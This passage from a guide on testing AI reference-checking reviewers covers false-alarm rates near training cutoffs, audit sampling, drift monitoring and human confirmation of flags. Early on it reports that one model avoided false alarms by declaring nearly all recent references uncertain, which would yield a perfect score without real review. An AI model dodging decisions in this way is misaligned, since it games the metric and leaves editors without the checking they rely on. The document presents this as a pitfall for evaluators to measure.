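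Sending an item for lookup should not count as a false alarm, but the team needs to count these requests too, because a reviewer could otherwise get a perfect score by never deciding anything. Qwen3-235B almost stopped deciding when Kim and colleagues gave it the same cutoff reminder as GPT-5.1. Its false-alarm rate on recent papers fell from 80.9% to zero among the references it still judged, but it was uncertain about 99.8% of the recent references and 95.3% of the older ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded more usefully. It was uncertain about 48.9% of recent references and only 8.7% of older ones.

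### Confirming that a false alarm is false

A reviewer that flags an item the team labelled genuine may be right. A manuscript can cite a real paper but misspell an author's name or give the wrong page numbers, and a reviewer that reports this has found a real error, even though the team didn't plant it.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, took questions with supporting passages and changed one fact in the passages, such as turning a 48% rise in attendance into a 35% rise. Models from three companies answered from the altered passages. The same models then judged every answer against the original passages, without knowing what had changed.

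An automatic label recorded whether each answer had adopted the planted error. If a judge flagged an answer that had avoided it, the flag counted as an apparent false positive. One person later reviewed 25 of these flags and confirmed none as false alarms. In 22 cases the judge had found a different, real error, in two the automatic label was wrong, and one was unclear. In one of the 22, the answer avoided the planted claim about the US securities regulator but wrongly credited that regulator with a lease accounting change made by another body.

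The label covered one error, but the judges had to look for any error. A reference test has the same weakness if the team labels an entry "genuine" because the paper exists and then asks the reviewer to report any fault.

Finding no false alarms in 25 cases is consistent with a true rate of up to about 12%. This figure comes from the rule of three, which puts the upper limit of the 95% interval at about 3/*n* after no events in *n* random cases. Even that limit is uncertain, because Selvam and Ghosh chose the cases to cover different kinds of answer rather than at random. The judges also had the original passages. A reviewer that rejects a September 2026 paper from memory has no such evidence, so the study gives no reason to trust its alarms.

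Real references can also be mislabelled as faulty. Kim and colleagues found 27 such cases when they audited their data. Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of them and Opus 4.7 had flagged 8. Before the correction, those false alarms would have counted as correct detections.

A person should look up all 70 genuine references flagged in the editor's no-date run and compare every detail with the record. At two minutes each, this takes less than two and a half hours. The checker should not know which run an alarm came from, and should classify each one as a real fault, a wrong label, a false alarm or unclear. If two of the eight earlier alarms and six of the 62 later ones turn out to be real faults, the false-alarm rates become 3% and 28%, and the gap shrinks from 27 points to 25.

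If there are too many alarms to check them all, the team should draw a random sample from each period, because choosing the most suspicious alarms would distort the rates.

### Monitoring after launch

A review system that does well in tests in December 2026 may do worse later. NIST concludes that developers and operators need to test before launch and repeatedly afterwards, but the experts it consulted had not settled how often to test or how much of the work people should do. The log should at least record enough to diagnose each alarm later.

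| What to log | What it helps to find |
|---|---|
| Supplied date | An old template or a faulty clock |
| Item's date and model's cutoff | Alarms that cluster among recent items |
| Stated reason | A wrong date, unfamiliarity or a suspicion of staging |
| Model name and time of review | A change in the model or service |
| Lookup result and person's decision | Whether the alarm was false |

The operator can then group the items by publication month and divide each month's confirmed false alarms by the number of items reviewed from that month. A sudden rise at a particular month suggests that the reviewer is treating a date near that month as today's date, while a gradual rise is consistent with training data that covers later months more thinly. An overall rate would hide this pattern. It can also rise when the reviewer hasn't changed, because the share of references published after the cutoff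 grows over time.

Every new model calls for a retest, but the operator may not know that the model has changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes "version drift", in which a provider changes how it delivers the same model, from "product drift", in which it replaces or removes the model behind a name. In both cases, the response may give no sign of the change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found changes in bias between June and August even under a fixed model version. One measure halved while a related one stayed the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the shift. The operator of a review system therefore has reason to count false alarms, catches and lookup requests separately, and to repeat a small test every month or so even if the provider announces no change.

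*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing every update on both a fixed set of items and a fresh one. On the fixed set, the team can calculate

D = items with a different outcome / all items.

If 30 of the 600 references get a different outcome after an update, D is 5%, and someone should inspect those 30, since the change may be an improvement. D also misses cases where the outcome stays the same but the reason changes, such as a reference that used to be flagged for a wrong DOI and is now flagged for a "future" date.

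The fresh set of references matters because the training cutoff changes from model to model. If the editor switches to a model with a June 2026 cutoff, references from April and May 2026 no longer fall after the cutoff. The team then has to sort the old references again and add newer ones.

However well a system scores on these tests, it should not send accusations automatically. ICLR and ACL had people check flagged references before rejecting papers. An editor should likewise have a named person look up each flagged item and decide whether to write to the authors. That person should also check a random sample of the references that the AI reviewer passed, because the log of alarms doesn't show the problems it missed.
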